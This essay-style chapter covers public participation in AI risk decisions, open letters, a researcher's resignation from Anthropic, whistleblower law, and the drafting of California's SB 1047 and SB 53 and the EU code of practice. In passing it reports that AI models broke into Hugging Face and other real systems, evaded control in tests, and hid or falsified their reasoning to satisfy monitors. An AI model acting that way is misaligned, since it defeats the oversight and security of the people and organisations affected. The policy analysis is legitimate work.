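If technical expertise doesn't settle which risks are acceptable, people without it have to take part in the decision. Senator Ted Kennedy praised the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 for taking responsibility, but complained that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies, repeats Kennedy's criticism and applies it to AI. He accepts that scientists such as Hinton gave important warnings, but says those warnings don't settle what to do next. He wants governments to hear from the people who will use AI and from those whose livelihoods it may disrupt.

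Stilgoe also regarded talk of existential risk as a distraction from present harms such as biased and unaccountable decisions. That is a claim about how likely the risk is, and a social scientist has no more authority than a computer scientist to dismiss a danger without evidence. His case for public involvement doesn't depend on dismissing existential risk, because people have a stronger claim to be heard when the harm they might suffer is larger.

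In *Humanists and social scientists must help shape the future of AI*, Dirks (2023) asks for anthropologists, philosophers and community leaders to work with engineers on the basic rules. Chris Olah of Anthropic has also said that the questions are bigger than computer science. Such people would bring useful knowledge. An economist can estimate what a needless rule would cost, an anthropologist may notice that a harm which looks minor in California is serious in India, and a philosopher can show that someone's views about risk are inconsistent. But none of them is entitled to choose the acceptable risk for everyone else, any more than the engineers are. In a democracy, that choice belongs to elected representatives, who can use public hearings like those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 to find out what people will accept and why.

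The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to the risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. This is a further reason for sharing the decision. The developer is the first to lose income from a needless rule, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the public. If developers choose the threshold themselves, even honest ones are likely to set it higher than the public would.

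## Open letters and resignations

Few AI researchers advise a government directly. Those who want to influence policy usually sign an open letter, and a few resign and tell the public why. Signing requires little sacrifice, so organisers can collect thousands of names, whereas a researcher who resigns gives up a job and sometimes a fortune.

### Letters from 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023 Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among them, but Elon Musk was almost the only head of an AI company who signed, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*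 No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a statement by asking for much less. Its single sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 business leaders and researchers had signed by the end of May (Durrani, 2023, *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*). The statement made no demand, so nobody could later check whether signatories had kept to it. It may have helped to make AI safety a respectable subject before Britain held an international summit on it that November. But the British prime minister had discussed existential threats with the same three company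 heads a few days before the statement came out.

In 2025, campaigners went back to making demands. In September, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three research organisations launched during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human permission, and on how to enforce the bans. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

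In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and well-known figures from the political left and right. No country with a frontier AI company had passed such a ban by December 2026.

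### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter. They warned that AI might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its rivals would keep going. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that progress deliberately.

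The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this made the letter easier to sign, since people could support preparing for a slowdown without believing it should start now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later.

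Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the letter within a week but wanted more than its signatories had requested. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Two months later, the government produced the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

### What a signature is worth

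A signature is good evidence that the signer accepts a statement and doesn't mind others knowing. This has some value because, after the heads of three leading companies had called extinction a serious risk, their employees could hardly dismiss it as science fiction.

People sign the same statement for different reasons. The astronomer Martin Rees signed the 2023 extinction statement, then explained that he worried less about a takeover by superintelligent machines than about society's dependence on large networks, such as power grids, that can fail all at once. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found similar ambiguity in the July letter, whose signatories wanted time to "address emerging risks". He suspects that the public would take this to mean the recent hacking incidents, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agrees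 that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it was right to leave it that way because it brought in more signatures.

The strength of a demand also affects who will sign a letter. Company heads signed the extinction statement, which made no demands of them, but almost none signed the pause letter, which called on them to stop work. Both companies supported the July letter, which addressed its request to the government. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their own employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. They took a bigger risk than the company heads, because their employers could reject the request and remember who had made it.

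It is hard to tell from a letter how many people disagree with it. Andrew Trask compared the July signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The rest presumably include people who objected, people who never saw the letter, and many who work in areas such as sales. Congress would learn much more about opinion inside the companies from an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff.

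### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He spent most of three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He switched to safety research a week before he left, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry.

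He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The people building AI, he said, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and senior staff admitted more fear in private than in the press. He thought many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic did, but believed no rival would be as responsible, so they had to get there first.

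Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity, though he still held some in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the sacrifice was probably large. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because companies in a race have to cut corners.

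Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the evaluator METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

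This support matters because Coxon's central claim was about what other people believe. From one departing employee it was hearsay, but his colleagues confirmed it from their own experience. Hubinger did not endorse everything Coxon said. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, and his estimate covers ten years, which extends well past the end of the decade. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together. People who see the unreleased models apparently still disagree enormously about how dangerous they are.

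By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw it was smaller. Still, Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher, got only 6.1 million views when he posted a similar warning on leaving OpenAI in May 2024.

### The three weeks afterwards

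Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", but signed the Accord with company leaders on 29 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

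Much of the "global reckoning" about AI had begun before Coxon resigned, although a Hindustan Times profile, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, credits him with starting it. On 29 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training while they investigated the summer's incidents. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that he favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules. On the day of the post, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems.

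Coxon almost certainly caused Hubinger and Marks to speak when they did, since they were replying to him, and he probably prompted Cruz. His effect on the companies is harder to judge. On 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, yet by the end of September it had paused training of its most capable models. Coxon's post may have prompted the pause, but so may the new incidents or Amodei's essay, which could itself have been partly a response to Coxon.

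In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes Coxon's huge audience mainly to timing. More senior people had said much the same since 2023, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes and were ready to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

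### Whether to stay or leave

Coxon asked other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The case for leaving runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should knowingly help a project that puts other people's lives at serious risk without their consent, unless their help makes the project safer overall.
2. Frontier AI development is such a project.
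3. This researcher's work helps it along and doesn't make it safer overall.
4. So this researcher should leave.

The case for staying starts from what would happen next:

1. The company will build the model whether or not this researcher leaves.
2. Whoever takes over the job will probably care less about safety.
3. Someone who stays can influence decisions and find out about dangers that outsiders can't see.
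4. So if this researcher leaves, a catastrophe becomes slightly more likely.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire a keener man who will develop them faster. A person who looks only at consequences should tell George to take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George spending his life on work he believes is wrong.

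AI researchers are in a less clear-cut position than George, since many of them think their work may also cure diseases. For them, the case for leaving depends heavily on its third premise. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, and a friend had once urged him to give it up because it could be dangerous for the world. Hubinger's job is to make models safer, so he can more plausibly deny the premise, but he would still have to consider whether his work mostly helps Anthropic sell its models sooner.

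The case for staying also depends on the job. A researcher who is easy to replace shouldn't expect much influence from staying, because the company may well act the same whether or not they are there. A head of safety whose objections sometimes delay a release has a better argument, but ought to be able to name a recent decision they changed.

Staff can also decide in advance what would make them leave. Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. A researcher who stays at a company because they believe its rivals are less responsible should be able to say what would prove that belief wrong. Staff at every company can make this argument, but their companies can't all be the most responsible.

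People who resign don't always lose influence. Coxon had far more in the week after he resigned than in his four months at Anthropic. But he could do this only once, and the tenth person to resign would probably attract much less attention. Hubinger and Marks stayed and spoke publicly, which may be the best option for people whose employers will tolerate it. Benton moved to METR, where he can work on the same dangers from outside.

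### Newport's charge

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the colleagues who agreed with Coxon than by Coxon himself. As he sees it, they announced that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction, admitted that they probably couldn't prevent an accident, and showed no interest in stopping.

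Newport's demand covers only one kind of AI agent. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He wants the companies to stop developing agents that have hacking tools, few checks on their actions and a model without its usual guardrails, and that run unsupervised for long periods. He thinks dropping these agents would cost the companies almost no revenue. He doubts that they could become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence, but he expects them to do a lot of harm.

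Marks had already given the usual reasons for carrying on, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone and keep working until there is one, just as a factory owner may sincerely support a pollution limit while matching her competitors' emissions. But this defence gets weaker as the possible harm gets worse. Soares points out that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately. Someone who believes Hubinger's figure and works mainly on making models more capable doesn't seem to have a good answer to Newport.

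Newport's remedy is less convincing. Some of the agents that best fit his description were in OpenAI's own safety tests. Without such tests, the models would be just as capable, and people would know less about the danger. His proposal makes more sense for agents outside the laboratory, but it would probably cost companies more revenue than he expects, because customers want software that can work for hours unattended.

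### Vagueness and publicity

Other critics complained that Coxon had told people to be afraid without telling them what to do. Forlini writes that Coxon offered no proof, proposed no legislation and named no dangerous project to shut down. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

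Coxon agrees with Krietzberg about the label, saying he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He did briefly suggest remedies. In the Turkish translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. People who warn of a danger don't have to know how to remove it. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because Coxon showed that many insiders are frightened but gave outsiders little help in judging whether their fear is justified.

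A more cynical view is that the alarm is good for business. Investors may pay more for a technology if they think it is powerful enough to end the world, and large companies might find strict rules easier to meet than small ones would. Some AI enthusiasts described the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to get such rules. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Non-profit researchers quickly promoted his statements, as campaigners for almost any cause would have done. Some of the researchers had funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.

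Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares, so the theory that he was advertising for the company doesn't fit the facts well. His OpenAI equity gave him some interest in the industry's success, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise its value. It is more reasonable to suspect advertising when the warnings come from executives who stand to profit from a share sale. Even then, outsiders learn more by checking whether the executives support rules that would cost their own companies money than by guessing at their motives.

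### Staff fears in November

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought training should stop altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

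OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is a good objection to never releasing the models, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased at the time.

These sources described what the models had done, the sort of detail that Coxon's critics had found lacking. But they spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't question them or ask to see the test results. "Many" employees could also mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*.

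### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees have had good reasons to keep quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for "a right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

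American law had changed only a little by December 2026. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and most states protect only people who report a breach of the law. California's SB 53 protects some warnings about AI safety, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An employee who sees a model hide its reasoning may not know whether 50 people could die because of it. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but this doesn't obviously protect someone who warns of a danger that is legal.

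Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would close much of this gap. It would protect AI company staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

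Grassley's bill would have made little difference to Coxon, who had already resigned and accused nobody of breaking the law. It would matter more to people who want to keep their jobs, but they might struggle to prove that a company dismissed them for speaking up, since an employer can usually give another reason. Laws of this kind also tend to protect reports to managers or officials rather than conversations with journalists. The bill would therefore give the people who spoke to Mills a reason to take their test results to the government, where somebody could check them.

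## Expert advice and the writing of frontier AI law

California has the clearest record of what happens to scientists' proposals when legislators try to turn them into law, because it produced three texts on the same subject in little more than a year: SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; a report by experts whom he then commissioned; and SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

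### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to stop AI models from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing thresholds.

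The state's Attorney General could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have been as high as $100 million.

Scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Hinton and Bengio called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the modern AI boom, opposed it. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with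 their models, and that the shutdown rule would scare people away from the open models that universities depend on. Andrew Ng, another well-known Stanford researcher, thought legislators should regulate harmful applications and leave the general-purpose technology alone.

The final text addressed part of Li's complaint. The shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer still controlled, so nobody had to be able to shut down a copy that a university had downloaded. Anyone who spent more than $10 million extensively retraining another company's model would have legally become its developer. But before releasing a model, the original developer still had to consider what others might turn it into. Li thought this was unfair to developers, but for people worried about biological weapons it was one of the bill's main attractions, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

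Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that the technology industry lobbied intensely against SB 1047, which would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Legislators passed it anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

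### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. These complaints suggest that the bill covered too little in one respect and too much in another. Both could be true, but a bill that addressed both would have been much more complicated.

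Newsom said that safety protocols must be adopted without waiting for a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone, but on the basis of evidence and science. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. His complaints about scope were therefore probably not decisive. The bigger difference between the bills is that SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audits and most of the financial penalties. Newsom may have changed his mind about scope, but more likely he cared most about what SB 1047 would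 have made companies do.

### The experts' report

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Li; the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill.

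Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had earlier asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching rules. The report kept that concern but defined evidence broadly to include simulations, tests that try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. It noted that people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It also recommended rules that produce evidence, as Stephen Casper and his colleagues had wanted process rules to do.

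Much of the report is about companies that withheld what they knew from the public. In the 1970s and 1980s, ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company stressed uncertainty in public. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but it finds them very secretive. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 31 per cent for telling the public how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for disclosing how people used their models.

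The empirical analysis that Newsom had asked for also found that the danger had grown since his veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a virology test, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each warned that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. These findings gave Newsom more reason to act than he had in 2024.

The recommendations were mostly about information. The experts wanted companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because some companies threatened in their terms of service to ban people who looked for flaws. They suggested that whistleblower laws might protect contractors and cover reports of dangers even when no law had been broken. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. None of the eight principles dealt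 with who should pay when a model causes harm.

### What SB 53 kept

In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill, with provisions based on the experts' recommendations, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the final law, which took effect in January 2026. It differs from both earlier texts:

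| | SB 1047 | Experts' report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Avoid general tests of company size; use computing only as a first filter | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Duties** | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Disclose safety practices and tests; protect outside evaluators | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
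| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, even if the incident only raised the risk of critical harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; start with a narrow definition | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly for actual harm |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Consider covering contractors and lawful but dangerous conduct | Only employees whose job includes managing the gravest risks |
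| **Liability and penalties** | Up to 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent; damages | No principle on liability | Up to $1 million per violation |

The experts wrote that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" were key instruments for transparency. SB 53 repeats the sentence almost word for word in its opening findings, but leaves out third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reports that amendments addressing opponents' concerns removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats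 New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

The legislature did not follow the experts' advice about scope, but it kept their method for later reviews. The experts had warned against general tests of company size, because small companies can build very influential models, and against relying on computing alone. The law uses a revenue test and a computing test. It also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to work out and whether outsiders can check. These closely match three questions that the experts said anyone setting a threshold should ask.

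The experts still seem to have made a difference. Newsom had already vetoed one frontier AI bill, and he would have found it awkward to veto a second that followed the advice of his own panel. The experts had the most influence on disclosure, which the companies found easiest to accept. Most leading developers already published safety frameworks, according to the law's findings. SB 53 improves on this by requiring them to follow what they publish, although each company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes a reason.

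Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not qualify. If an employee who does qualify shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also sue, whereas members of the public can't sue a company for breaking the rest of the law, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

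The testing incidents of summer 2026 show how much the definition of an incident matters. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the break-in, because its definition included autonomous model behavior and control failures if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition, to avoid overwhelming officials with reports, and expected the state to widen it as it learned. The first annual summary of reports under SB 53 is due in January 2027.

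SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore could not regulate how developers manage those risks, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research.

California has started to revive some of the lost proposals. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Cuéllar and Scott Singer, the other lead writer of the experts' report, have since contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,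 2026), a Carnegie study of how California should put SB 53 into practice.

### The European code of practice

In Europe, experts wrote the details after the legislature had passed the law. The EU's AI Act required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but did not say exactly how. The European Commission's AI Office therefore organised the drafting of the voluntary code of practice. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Bengio led the group on technical ways of reducing risk.

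The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Companies complained throughout that the drafts required more than the Act did, while campaigners objected that the companies had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, pointed out that model providers got their own workshops with the chairs.

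Both sides could point to changes in the text. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Civil society groups protested. The final code names only four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But providers must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, so the campaigners recovered part of what they had lost. The code also kept independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

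Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 26 companies on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The code matters more now that the Commission can fine providers for breaking the Act.

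The European experts got more on two of the points that California dropped. The code calls for outside evaluation and for a first report within five days of a provider learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. It probably helped that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk was already law, so companies could argue with the chairs about details but could not remove the duty. In California, the experts gave their advice before the legislature had settled on any duty, so opponents could still remove whole provisions.

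### The International AI Safety Report

The experts in California and Brussels proposed or drafted rules, whereas the International AI Safety Report summarises the science and makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. Bommasani and colleagues, who relied on the first full edition of January 2025, record that it involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The second edition, published in February 2026, involved more than 100 experts.

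The writers review published research and send drafts to the advisory panel and outside reviewers. The panel can comment, but the writers decide what goes in the report, which gives them more freedom from governments than the IPCC's authors have. The writers note where experts disagree. The first edition found clear evidence of harm from scams, fake intimate images, biased decisions and breaches of privacy. It found growing but unclear evidence about hacking, biological attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control. Some experts thought this second group of dangers was decades away, and others thought it might do serious harm within months.

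Because the report makes no recommendations, people with opposing politics can use it more easily. The California experts took their account of capabilities and risks from it, and the legislative committee that analysed SB 53 quoted its description of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait may act too late. The report therefore helped to shape the argument for a law without recommending one. Leaving out recommendations also protects its writers from Roger Pielke's charge of stealth advocacy.

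Because the report makes no recommendations, the experts who wrote it have little say in what happens next. Supporters of a new law can quote its warning about waiting too long, and opponents can quote its warning about useless rules. A government can also praise the report and do nothing. The California experts had to add principles of their own before legislators had anything to write into a bill. Even without recommendations, a report still influences policy through its choice of subjects, since a risk with its own chapter looks more important than one in a footnote.

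### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has set a similar limit on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and asked it for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates. Governments discuss the panel's findings at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so that the scientists do not have to negotiate policy. The panel does not cover military uses of AI, so its work leaves out some of the decisions that Leo XIV considers most serious.

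The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both avoid making recommendations, but this has not won the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. It did not endorse the report's second edition. In February 2026 it also called the UN panel an overreach and voted against appointing its members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The United States objected to the United Nations having a role in governing AI, so more cautious wording from the scientists would hardly have changed its position. Some other governments might have stayed away, though, if either body had made recommendations.

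### Who chooses the experts

Newsom chose his own advisers, and one of them, Li, had publicly opposed the bill he had just vetoed. Officials can often get the answer they want by picking advisers who already believe it, without pressuring them. The advisers would then be sincere, but the public would learn very little from their agreement with the official who chose them.

Several facts count against that reading of the California report. Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, was among the reviewers of the draft, and anyone could comment on it. The report also warned that the danger was growing and that companies should not be the only ones to assess it, which an opponent of regulation would be unlikely to write. But reviewers only advise, and the three leaders made the final decisions. The report's silence on liability also suited those who, like Li, had objected to holding developers liable for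 what other people did. That doesn't show that she kept liability out, but a panel with a leader from each side of the argument would have attracted less suspicion.

When many governments choose the experts, as they do at the United Nations, it is harder for any one government to rig the selection. But they may choose people nobody objects to, who are not always the people who know the most.

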